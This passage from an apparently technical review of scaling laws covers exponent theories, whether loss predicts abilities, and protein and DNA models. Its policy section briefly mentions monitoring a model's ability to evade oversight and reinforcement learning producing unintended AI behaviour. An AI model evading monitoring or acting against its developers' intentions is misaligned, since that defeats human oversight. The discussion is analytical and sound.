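The random walks are evidence against the idea that a power law in the loss requires one in the data, which the quantization model and most of the spectral theories assume. Some of the result is unsurprising, since counting transitions gives a loss that falls as 1/D, but counting does not explain the exponent of 0.75 or the power law in model size. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that power laws might develop in the network's internal activations even if the data have none. That would allow a version of the spectral theory to hold, but nobody has yet measured whether it happens.

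The lower half of the table is evidence against fixed exponents. The networks and the vocabulary are the same in all four rows, yet α falls by half as the data become more like language. The comparison with 1/3 needs care because these networks have only two layers and grow only in width. If the loss falls as 1/m, α should be close to 1 for narrow networks, where the token table dominates the parameter count, and close to 1/2 for wide ones. All the values of α in the table are roughly within that range. But the position within the range should depend on the vocabulary size, and here it depends on the data. The values of β are also all above 1/3.

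Defenders of universality can reply that the simplified data fall outside the class. The team estimates an entropy of 5.40 nats for token pairs and 3.18 for web text. Converted to a spread of scores as before, these are roughly 3.7 and 5, and the boundary for this vocabulary is about 4.7. In the random walks, every neighbor is equally likely and every other node is impossible, so there are none of the near-ties that slow learning in the one-third law. The reply is reasonable, but if it is right, the exponents depend on the data. Barkeshli and colleagues add that their graph results depended on a careful search for good training settings, so those exponents are less certain than the ones for text.

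Physics data also give different exponents. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) cites a fit of the additive law to particle jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, with α = 0.44 and β = 0.22, which give a = 0.33. It also cites work in which changing the training data altered the exponents of an unchanged architecture.

### An exponent calculated from the text

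Cagnetta and colleagues reverse Liu and Gore's division. In their theory, the text determines the data exponent, which is the same across a broad class of deep networks, and the architecture changes only the coefficient. They also describe a universality class, but its exponents vary between datasets.

Their argument starts from how far back a model can usefully look. The entropy of the next token falls as the model sees more of the preceding text, and the excess over its final value shrinks as n^(−h), where n is the number of preceding tokens. The correlation between tokens n places apart weakens as n^(−c). In a collection of D tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about D^(−1/2), so real ones stand out only up to the distance n* at which the two are equal:

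n* = D^(1/(2c))

If the network quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the remaining loss is the excess entropy at n*, and

L − L₀ ∝ D^(−h/(2c))

For a collection of simple children's stories, the measured values h = 0.325 and c = 0.88 give β = 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, h = 0.265 and c = 0.94 give β = 0.141. Transformers trained from scratch on each collection had exponents that agreed with these predictions within the errors over most of the range. The formula has no adjustable parameters, although h comes from the losses of trained models because long passages repeat too rarely to count. Transformers and two other kinds of model gave consistent results.

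The theory does not cover model size, so it does not predict a by itself. Combining its data exponents with α = 1/3 would give a = 0.36 and 0.30, well below the 0.5 measured in sweeps on text.

Liu and Gore quote a range of 0.14 to 0.19 for these exponents and suggest that each theory is right at a different stage of training. Early on, a model's predictions are still flat, and the statistics of the data determine the exponent. Later, the predictions become peaked, and the loss follows the one-third law.

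If both exponents are right for the same text, some such change of regime has to happen. In Cagnetta's experiments only the amount of data limits the model, whereas the one-third law describes a single pass through the data. A model that can reuse its data for as long as that helps should do at least as well as one that sees them once. But if the single-pass loss kept falling as D^(−0.33) and the data-limited loss only as D^(−0.19), the single-pass loss would eventually be lower, which is impossible. Cagnetta's tests do not rule out that the data-limited curve steepens with more data, because their models reached contexts of only a few tens of tokens.

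Part of the gap may also come from the loss floor. Cagnetta and colleagues rescale the whole loss when they compare predictions at different context lengths, which treats the floor as negligible. Neglecting the floor could lower both the prediction and the measurement, much as it lowered Kaplan's exponents.

### Audio, pixels and diffusion

For audio models that predict codes through a softmax, the universality view again predicts a = 1/2. The SODA sweep gave about 0.4 and Khandelwal's fit gave 0.62, and SODA's α is about twice the predicted 1/3. These mismatches may arise because codes that keep full acoustic detail are too unpredictable for the peaked regime. Researchers who offer this explanation should measure the entropy of the next code before the sweep. Otherwise, it could be used to explain any mismatch.

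The prediction for pixels depends on resolution. With 256 color values, the boundary lies at a spread of about 3.3. Henighan's estimate of 602 nats for an 8-by-8 photograph is 3.1 nats per color value, which corresponds to a spread of just under 3, so these images fall on the flat side. As resolution rises, neighboring pixels become more alike, so the distributions sharpen and β should settle at 1/3. The width mechanism is also in doubt for pixels. The 256 rows of the output layer need not overlap once the network is more than 256 numbers wide, so superposition would have to arise among internal features. Henighan's values of α moved away from 1/3 as resolution rose, although uncertain floors could have distorted them.

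Diffusion models usually have no softmax at the output and minimize a squared error, so the near-tie argument does not fix β. The width and depth laws could survive, since both Peng's attention models and the superposition experiments used squared error. In that case α would stay at 1/3, and

a = β/(β + 1/3)

would vary with the data. Chickering's a of 0.5 would then be a coincidence. The single-image fit in the video diffusion study, with α near 0.29 and a higher β, matches this pattern better, but it is a rough fit. Attention contains softmaxes too, and Liu and Gore list attention among the peaked distributions, so a defender could argue for β = 1/3 even here.

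Liu and Gore also expect mixtures of experts to change only the coefficients if the mechanisms stay the same. The gap between the exponents of Shukor's and Wu's sparse models (a = 0.36 and 0.65) contradicts this, unless it comes from how the two teams measured a.

A decisive test would vary width, depth and training steps separately in an image or audio model with a well-determined floor. A width exponent reliably different from 1, or a time exponent different from 1/3 in a model with peaked predictions, would refute the claim that the exponents do not depend on the data. Another test would keep the text but replace the softmax. Liu and colleagues suggest output layers that choose among groups of tokens in stages and so never produce one distribution over the whole vocabulary. The time exponent should change if the softmax causes the slow learning, and stay the same if the statistics of the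 text cause it.

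## Whether a lower loss predicts particular abilities

The theories of dimension, spectra and universality all predict the average loss over all tokens in a dataset. But to know whether a future model could help make a weapon, we need to forecast a specific ability. Deriving such a forecast from scaling laws requires four premises.

1. The loss in the domain follows a trend that forecasters can extrapolate to a larger model.
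2. The loss determines the ability in question.
3. Forecasters know what level of that ability is dangerous.
4. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict its data, decides the level. Later training and tools such as web search change it little.

### Extrapolating the loss

Extrapolation works well while the training recipe stays the same, but recipes change over several years. The law that Videau's team fitted predicted the loss of the largest held-out text models to within about 1.5%. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 models that it had trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on one fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and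 by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Extending the old line would therefore have greatly underestimated the later fall in loss.

The break is consistent with the scaling laws, which relate loss to parameters, tokens and compute rather than to date. OpenAI knew how much compute its models would get and how its recipe had changed, and may well have foreseen the break. Part of it could also be an artifact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects one, and that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small, though Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve. Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, so a test on code exaggerates their progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, looked into this using models whose parameters anyone can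 download, and found that their losses on mixtures of code, web text and other data were strongly correlated. This is reassuring about the method, but Ivanov did not check OpenAI's own models.

### Equal loss and equal ability

The best evidence that loss determines ability comes from models of different sizes that reach the same loss. Henighan and colleagues trained networks on generated mathematics problems of difficulty levels 3 to 10 and tested them on levels 1 to 19. Networks with the same training loss did almost equally well whatever their size, even on problems harder than any in the training set, so larger networks did better only because they had a lower loss. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports the same for text. Models with equal loss had equal scores on a range of tasks, provided they shared a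 training corpus, tokenizer and architecture.

An ability can keep improving after the generative loss has nearly flattened. Henighan's team took its models of 32-by-32 pictures, replaced the output layer with a classifier and continued training on ImageNet labels. The classification error fell as a pure power law in model size, and it kept falling beyond about 10 million parameters, where the generative loss had nearly flattened. By the team's fit, the total loss drops only 4% between 10 million and a billion parameters, from 2.41 to 2.32 nats per color value, but the reducible part nearly halves, from 0.21 to 0.12. Classification may therefore have followed the reducible loss, while a forecaster who looked at the total would have expected progress to stop. The team adds that pre-training may also have helped by preventing the overfitting that affected networks trained on the labels alone.

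Some abilities barely affect the loss, such as drawing a picture that matches its caption. By comparing the loss with and without captions, Henighan's team estimated that its billion-parameter models got about 8 nats of information about a picture from its caption. The loss for the whole picture is over 6,000 nats, so a model that ignored captions would have a loss only about 0.1% higher, although anyone using it would notice at once. The information gained from captions also followed a different trend from the loss, growing with the logarithm of model size. On that trend, a model would need about 3 trillion parameters to use a fifth of the information in a caption, twice the share that a billion-parameter model uses.

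### Several abilities in one family of models

Manakul and colleagues measured several abilities of the 64 SODA speech models in their sweep. The rank correlation between loss and speech-recognition errors was about 0.95, and for HellaSwag, a test of text knowledge, it was 0.89. But a rank correlation shows only how closely the models' order on one measure matches their order on the other, not how much an ability improves when the loss falls by a given amount.

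| Measure | 135 million parameters | 600 million | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, word errors | 28.1% | 10.2% | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| Speech synthesis, word errors | 11.2% | 7.6% | 6.9% | 6.1% |
| Acoustic understanding, correct | 70.0% | 70.1% | 70.6% | 70.4% |
| Telling spoken words from non-words, correct | 56.3% | 58.9% | 60.6% | 61.8% |
| Text knowledge (HellaSwag), correct | 28.7% | 35.8% | 44.5% | 52.6% |

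Speech recognition improved greatly and then more slowly, acoustic understanding stayed where it was, and text knowledge rose from just above the 25% that guessing gives to more than half. Manakul and colleagues compared these results with lines fitted to the 64 smaller models. Speech recognition and acoustic understanding were worse than the lines predicted, word recognition was better, and text knowledge was far better. The team concludes that loss reliably predicts later performance, which is true of the direction of change but not of the level. The four models differ only in size and all saw the same data, so the smallest trained on about 940 times its compute-optimal number of tokens and the largest on about 4.5 times. The table therefore does not show how abilities change along the compute-optimal path.

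The choice of data can matter more than scale. On a test of spoken grammar, the largest SODA model scored 52.4%, where guessing gives 50%. A model of 1.7 billion parameters, trained only on the codes for what a speaker says and with about a fortieth of the compute, scored 58.6%. The team also trained two models of 600 million parameters on 500 billion tokens each, one on eight languages and one on English. The English model was better on every English test. But after further training to translate speech, the multilingual model scored 20.9 on Spanish, by a standard measure of translation quality, and the English one 13.5. Du's condition of a shared corpus is therefore essential, because without it a model can be better in general but worse at the ability of interest.

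### Abilities that appear suddenly

Even with the same corpus, an ability may not improve smoothly as loss falls. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small language models did no better than chance and large ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that most of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

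Suppose that a question has a ten-token answer and that a partly correct answer earns nothing. If a model's average loss on those ten tokens is ℓ, the probability that it produces the whole answer is

e^(−10ℓ)

When ℓ falls from 0.69 to 0.22 and then to 0.05, this probability rises from 0.1% to 11% to 61%. The loss declines steadily, while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Many of these jumps disappear when the score gives partial credit.

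The jump matters for forecasting danger, whatever its cause. Many harmful projects succeed only if every step is right, so the all-or-nothing score is often the relevant one. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's argument still helps forecasters, because the loss on the correct answers shows progress before the score moves.

Du and colleagues doubted that scoring alone explains emergent abilities. They plotted performance against loss instead of model size. On some tasks, models performed no better than guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even when the score was continuous. This also explains why some small models have supposedly emergent abilities, since a small model trained on enough data can reach the same loss as a large one. But it makes extrapolation difficult, because results at losses above the threshold can't be used to predict where it lies.

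SODA's text scores from 2026 follow this pattern. Across the 64 sweep models, HellaSwag accuracy did not improve as the loss fell from 4.0 to 3.6, then rose from 25% to 32% as the loss fell to 3.4. A team whose best model had a loss of 3.6 would have had no reason to expect the rise. The scoring may explain part of the flat stretch, because a model gets credit only when it ranks the right continuation first out of four. In 2026, Kangaslahti and colleagues found sudden improvements within groups of examples, which also suggests that a smooth average can hide real jumps. Researchers still disagree about how often this happens and whether anyone can locate a threshold before a model crosses it.

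### What each theory adds

The manifold, spectral and universality theories would supply the exponents needed to extrapolate the loss, so small experiments would only have to estimate the coefficients. But none of these theories predicts what a model with a given average loss can do.

The quantization model does apply to single skills, and Michaud and colleagues proposed using it to forecast when a model will learn one. The forecast is sensitive to the skill's estimated frequency. With q = 0.35, a skill three times rarer than expected takes nearly seven times the forecast compute. Dangerous skills are probably rare in ordinary data, and the frequencies of rare skills are the hardest to estimate. Many dangerous skills will also combine several quanta. Nobody has yet measured the frequencies of skills in a natural dataset well enough to make such a forecast.

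If the model is right, later training on chosen tasks could also make the forecast wrong, because it makes a rare skill common in the training data. The network may then learn that skill much earlier than expected from its rank in the original text.

### Forecasting abilities directly

Some researchers skip the general loss and extrapolate the ability itself. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues trained a ladder of small models and fitted two formulas. The first predicts an intermediate loss from model size and number of training tokens, and the second predicts accuracy on a task from that loss. On four multiple-choice tests, the predictions for models of 7 and 13 billion parameters were within two percentage points of the measured accuracy. Training the ladder took about 1% of the compute used for the large models. The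 method works only for tasks on which the small models already show some progress, so it cannot predict an ability that appears only in larger models. It also assumes that the large model will be trained with the same data and recipe as the ladder.

A company may test a model on a few thousand requests and then release it to users who send billions, so testing can miss rare behaviors. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from the statistics of extremes, which is used to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river records. For each test request, the researchers estimated the probability that the model would respond with a given harmful behavior, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of requests, which allowed forecasts for up to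 a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. The method forecasts how an existing model will behave over more requests, but not how a larger model would behave.

A third approach projects overall ability forward in time. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, extends its trend, and estimates how much of the gain came from more compute and how much from better software. The index is closer than the loss to what people care about, but because it is an average, a dangerous ability could rise much faster than the index. It also doesn't help in domains without established benchmarks.

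### How much ability is dangerous

Even an accurate forecast of a score has to be compared with a level that would be harmful. AI companies define such levels in their safety frameworks, the published plans for managing risks from their most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evaluators can test whether a model has reached such a level by asking novices to simulate the key steps, some with the model and some without, and measuring how much the model raises their success rate.

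This experiment requires a finished model and human participants. Forecasting its result before training requires predicting a test score from the loss, then predicting from that score how much the model would help a novice, with an error at each step. Nobody has measured a general conversion between nats per token and a novice's success rate.

Voice cloning is a smaller example of this difficulty. Manakul and colleagues name impersonation and fraud as risks of their work, and they measured how closely synthesized speech resembles the speaker it imitates. The similarity score rose from 0.500 in the smallest SODA model to 0.555 at 600 million parameters, and was 0.560 in both larger models. A score of 0.560 alone is not enough to work out how many listeners a cloned voice would deceive. If that level of similarity is enough for fraud, a fairly small model already poses the risk, and forecasts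 for a much larger one would add little.

### Training after pre-training

The assumption that pre-training determines a model's level of ability has become much less reliable since 2024. Companies now follow pre-training with extensive reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. An analysis based on C = 6ND and a single loss does not cover this stage, which can improve an ability without changing the pre-training loss.

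OpenAI's models have gained abilities with little change in pre-training loss. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined index of abilities, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and infers that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from training after pre-training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before, and that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

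Ivanov tried to separate the two sources of progress in 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. A linear formula based on the pre-trained model's loss and the release date explained 90% of the variation in the Epoch index. At a fixed loss, the index still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the rate for the best open-weight models.

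That share is probably not constant. It was close to 100% for OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, if Mowshowitz is right, and must have been smaller in 2026, when the pre-training loss began to fall quickly again. A forecast based only on the loss is therefore best read as a forecast of what a model can do before later training, which may be far less than it can eventually do. Tools widen the gap, since a model connected to a search engine or a laboratory robot can do more with the same parameters.

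### Loss as a limit on AI development

In late 2026 these questions became part of a policy dispute. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI methods only harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. If so, a measure of compression should track general ability, however developers achieved the compression. He also proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on November 30 for agreed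 limits on how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards required before each step up.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but he says that he does not know what they will be and that perhaps nobody is testing for them (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss (quoted by Mowshowitz). This uncertainty matters less for a limit than for a forecast, because not knowing the next abilities is itself a reason for a cautious developer to stop at a given loss.

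Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws for text and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

His main objection is that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his comparisons. GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on the combined index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the weaker model.

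Kaplan also objects that developers could easily evade the limit by changing training in ways that worsen the loss without making the model less capable. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, however capable it is.

His remaining worry is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that behaves in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

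A more technical problem is that the same limit on loss per token would permit different models at different companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. The splitting changes the coefficients of the scaling laws but not the exponents. Measuring the loss per character on a shared test set would solve this, and Ivanov's comparison already uses a loss that does not depend on the tokenizer.

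Ivanov estimates that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, because models would keep improving at a fixed loss and companies could move more effort into later training. He is unsure whether this holds for closed models or once the cap is in force, and he says halving the speed may still be worthwhile.

Besides loss, Kaplan wants developers to track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. All three relate more directly to the danger than loss does. However, they describe models that already exist, whereas a scaling law lets a developer estimate a planned model's loss before training it.

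## Forecasting in a new domain: protein and DNA models

A developer can use a scaling law to estimate a planned model's loss only if someone has already trained smaller models of the same kind and fitted the law to them. Protein and DNA models show how well this works in a domain where researchers adopted scaling laws late. They also matter for policy, because the US government once set a separate compute threshold for them.

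A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The average chain in the standard databases has about 325 of them. DNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide. A language model can treat each amino acid or nucleotide as a token, so the loss means the same as it does for text. A model that gave every kind equal probability would have a loss of 3.0 nats per amino acid or 1.39 per nucleotide.

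### Two objectives on the same proteins

In *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained more than 300 transformers of 3.5 million to 10.7 billion parameters on 939 million protein sequences containing 194 billion amino acids. Some models learned by next-token prediction. Others learned by masking, predicting a hidden 15% of the amino acids from the rest of the chain on both sides. For each objective, they ran an isoFLOP sweep at seven compute budgets between 10^18 and 10^21 operations, training every model to completion.

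| Objective | a, from the sweep | Exponent for tokens | α | β | β/(α+β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.578 | 0.422 | 0.367 | 0.496 | 0.57 |
| Masked | 0.776 | 0.230 | 0.042 | 0.099 | 0.70 |

With ten times the compute, the best next-token model has about 4 times the parameters and 3 times the tokens, while the best masked model has 6 times the parameters and 1.7 times the tokens. Sparse models with eight experts gave nearly the same exponents for parameters, 0.57 for next-token models and 0.74 for masked models. The gap of 0.2 between the objectives is larger than the 0.11 to 0.14 that single studies found between text, images and speech.

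The α and β in the two rows are not comparable, because the two terms of the masked fit account for all of the loss and leave nothing for a loss floor. For a masked model with 880 million parameters trained with 10^21 operations, the terms add up to 2.00 nats, and the measured loss was 1.98. The exponents in that row therefore describe the total loss, and such exponents are always too small. The sweep exponents do not have this problem.

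Cheng and colleagues suggest that masked models need fewer new tokens because they learn more from each one. As with the similar argument about audio tokens, this advantage would have to grow with scale to change the exponent. The design of the sweep may also have raised both values of a, because the team excluded runs under two rules that steepen the fitted line wherever they affect the best model size found. The first rule left out any run that needed more than 200 billion tokens, which at the largest budget excluded every model below about 830 million parameters. The best masked model at that budget had 1.2 billion, so the sweep covered little of the range below the best size. The second rule left out runs of fewer than 20,000 steps, which removed the largest models at low budgets.

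The only other sweep of masked protein models gave a = 0.27. Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024), in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, trained models of 5 to 650 million parameters on at most 20.8 billion amino acids and took the losses from smoothed training curves. Every size leveled off at about 2.4 nats, so loss had hardly any minimum across model sizes to measure. A second method in the same paper gives a best size of 51 billion parameters for 10^17 operations, which is enough compute to train a model that large on only about a thousand proteins. Neither result gives a usable estimate of the best size.

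The loss of protein models seems to plateau as they grow. A 35-million-parameter model by Serrano and colleagues had a perplexity of 11.43 on held-out proteins, or 2.44 nats. Cheng's 10.7-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 10.21, or 2.32 nats, on proteins with no detectable relatives in its training data. The test sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but the loss of the larger model was only about 0.1 nats lower, even though it had about 300 times as many parameters.

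### What the gap does to the theories

The allocation exponent a differs between the two objectives, so protein sequences alone don't fix it. In text, the diffusion language models that learn to restore corrupted text also had a higher a than next-token models. The objective therefore has to count as part of the data. This is compatible with the dimension and spectral theories, because d and the spectrum both depend on what the network must predict.

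The theories still limit how high a can go. The manifold theory predicts that a is at most one half. The next-token value of 0.578 is above that limit by too little for present methods to resolve, but the masked value of 0.776 is far above it. The spectral theory with feature learning allows values up to two thirds, so it covers 0.578 but neither 0.776 nor the 0.70 from the additive fit. The quantization model keeps a below one half unless rarer skills need more parameters. For a to reach 0.776, the thousandth skill would have to need over 20 million times as many parameters as the first.

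Liu and Gore's universality argument predicts an exponent of one half for both objectives, but it applies only where predictions are sharply peaked. With 20 possible tokens, that requires a spread of scores above about 2.4. A loss of 2.3 nats corresponds to a spread between 1 and 2, so proteins fall outside the theory's scope. Protein results therefore don't contradict the theory, but it makes no prediction for them. It also doesn't explain the gap between the two objectives, because predictions are flat under both.

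No current theory predicts the masked exponent. The spectral theory could still fit if the cutoffs inflated the exponent by 0.1 or more, and a sweep with more unique data would settle whether they did.

### DNA and the choice of network

The first scaling studies of DNA compared types of network. Poli, Thomas and colleagues trained over 500 language models for *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024), mostly to compare transformers with hybrids that mix attention with operations that need less compute, such as convolutions. They repeated the comparison on DNA, with one token per nucleotide, and the networks ranked differently than on text. Together AI's *Evo* (2024) describes the resulting model, which has 7 billion parameters and uses a hybrid called StripedHyena. The developers chose StripedHyena because transformers scaled worse at single-nucleotide resolution.

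The best network for text is not the best for DNA, which already limits what one can carry over from text.

*dnaHNet* (2026) compared networks in a sweep of 4×10^18 to 8×10^19 operations. It fitted perplexity as a power of compute and got exponents of 0.06 for its own hierarchical network, 0.04 for StripedHyena 2 and 0.01 for transformers. Ten times the compute would lower the loss by 0.14, 0.09 and 0.02 nats. The fits have no loss floor, so the exponents cannot be compared with γ. If architecture changed only the coefficients, the networks would share a floor and γ, and the network with the highest loss would improve fastest because it would be furthest above the floor. But the transformers were the least efficient and improved slowest, so either the exponent depends on the network or the team did not find good settings for the transformers. The best hierarchical models also needed many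 more tokens for their size than the scaling laws for text imply.

Leaving out the floor will cause problems in newer work too. *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation* (2026) compares how loss falls with compute when proteins are represented as sequences of amino acids or of learned tokens. It fits a power law without a floor to six runs for each token set. Each token set has its own entropy per token, so the fitted exponents would differ even if the reducible loss fell at the same rate in all of them.

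Evo 2, the successor to Evo, is the largest published DNA model. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained one version with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion nucleotides and another with 40 billion parameters on 9.3 trillion. The larger version was better at completing genes and at predicting how fast messenger RNA decays. Both versions only matched the first Evo at predicting which genes bacteria need to survive, although the first Evo had used about 1/180 of the larger version's compute. In their repository, *Evo 2*, the developers list a later version with 20 billion parameters and describe its performance as equal to that of the 40-billion-parameter version.

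When Brixi and colleagues trained on whole genomes of complex organisms, which consist mostly of DNA that doesn't code for protein, the results on later tests were poor, so they switched to sequences in and around genes. The review *The DNA dialect* finds that DNA models with a lower pre-training loss generally do better on later tasks, but that the gains from size differ considerably between studies and that longer context also helps.

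### Do larger models predict mutations better?

The best-studied ability of protein models is predicting the effects of mutations. In a deep mutational scan, a laboratory makes hundreds or thousands of versions of a protein, usually with one amino acid changed in each, and measures how well each version works. A language model can score the same versions without extra training, using the probability it assigns to each mutated sequence. Researchers usually judge the model by the rank correlation between its scores and the laboratory's measurements.

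*A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) argues that protein models are still undertrained, even when developers train them far past the optimum for text, and that more scaling can improve them substantially. The evidence on mutations is less encouraging about further scaling.

Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, used 14 models of the same size, each trained on one year's release of a large protein database from 2011 to 2024. On 213 mutation datasets, the average correlation rose and fell from year to year, with a best value of 0.38. It fell between 2018 and 2021, even though the database gained a billion sequences. Each year had only one training run, so some of the movement may be chance, but a steady benefit from more data should still be visible across 14 releases.

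Laboratory labels helped far more. A simple linear model built on the network's activations reached 0.52 after training on 10% of each mutation dataset and about 0.675 after training on 80%. These numbers are somewhat inflated, because a random split puts mutations at the same position in both the training and the test set. *Fine-tuning Protein Language Models with Deep Mutational Scanning improves Variant Effect Prediction* (Lafita, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) avoided that problem by testing on proteins left out of the fine-tuning, and also found consistent gains.

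Spinner and colleagues attribute the stalled progress to the quality of the added data. New entries in the database increasingly resemble old ones, a few families and groups of organisms dominate it, and its sequences come from sources of uneven quality. Their results for individual proteins support this explanation. Predictions improved over the years for proteins with many known relatives but stayed flat or got worse for those with few. For beta-lactamase, a well-studied bacterial enzyme, the correlation rose from about 0.25 to over 0.6. They do not conclude that the data have run out, since a saturated model would not change so much with each release.

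Cheng and colleagues instead argue that larger models stopped helping because they lacked enough unique data. ESM-2, a family of masked protein models, improved only marginally between 3 and 15 billion parameters. Meta had trained it on about a trillion tokens by going through the same data 45 times. When Cheng's team trained a 3-billion-parameter masked model repeatedly on 15 billion amino acids, it overfitted badly. Adding sequences from DNA collected in environments such as soil and seawater stopped the overfitting. A fixed amount of unique data therefore limits the best model size.

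Their 10.7-billion-parameter model, trained on the larger collection with the same compute as the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, did better than ESM-2 on six of eight tests, equally well on one and worse on one. After fine-tuning, its correlation on a mutation test was 0.96, against 0.94 for ESM-2. The more diverse data therefore gave a real but small improvement.

Models with the same loss can also differ in ability if they were trained on different objectives. A next-token model with 7.2 billion parameters and a masked model with 880 million both had a loss of 1.98 nats, but the masked model was much better at predicting which parts of a folded protein touch, although its training used less than a tenth of the compute. The comparison is imperfect because predicting an amino acid from the amino acids on both sides is the easier task.

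Evo 2's performance also varied with the kind of data. Brixi and colleagues tested how well models tell harmful single-letter changes in human genes from harmless ones. For changes that altered a protein, the two Evo 2 models ranked fourth and fifth, behind ESM-1b, a much smaller and older protein model. For changes outside the protein-coding regions, Evo 2 was the best model tested.

### A compute threshold as a forecast

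Regulators who set a training-compute threshold are predicting that models above it are more likely to have dangerous abilities, and so deserve attention before anyone has tested them. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, set the threshold at 10^26 operations for AI models in general. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that the threshold was 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequences. Developers of models above these thresholds had to report to the government on their cybersecurity, safety testing and other risk management. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a policy center at Georgetown University, notes that the lower threshold would have given biological models more oversight than general ones.

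Several biological models have used more than 10^23 operations. Brixi and colleagues estimate that the protein models xTrimoPGLM and ESM3 used 6×10^23 and 1.1×10^24, and that the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2 used 2.3×10^24. The first Evo used less, at 1.3×10^22.

Scaling theory gives no reason to choose a threshold of 10^23 operations over 10^22 or 10^24, because the loss curve is smooth across that range. By Cheng's additive fit, a next-token protein model trained with 10^23 operations would have a loss about 0.05 nats per amino acid above its floor, and ten times the compute would remove about 0.02 nats of that. Some ability could still jump near the threshold, but the loss curve would not show where.

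The factor of 1,000 between the two thresholds is equally hard to derive. If γ is 1/6 in both domains, a biological model trained with 10^23 operations would have the same reducible loss as a general model trained with 10^26 if its coefficient were about 3.2 times smaller. Researchers could measure the coefficients, but reducing loss by one nat per amino acid doesn't add the same danger as reducing it by one nat per word fragment, and nobody knows how to convert between the two.

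Differences between tokens are another problem for a single line covering all biological sequences. Three nucleotides encode one amino acid, so a DNA model has to process at least three times as many tokens as a protein model to cover the same proteins, and it uses at least three times the compute at equal size. The forecast also depends on the training objective. Extending Cheng's sweeps to 10^23 operations gives about 25 billion parameters and 650 billion tokens for a next-token model, or 44 billion parameters and 380 billion tokens for a masked model. Cheng and colleagues estimate that public databases hold at least 600 billion unique amino acids after close duplicates are removed. The next-token model would thus be near the limit of this supply, and beyond that limit more compute would improve the model less than the law predicts.

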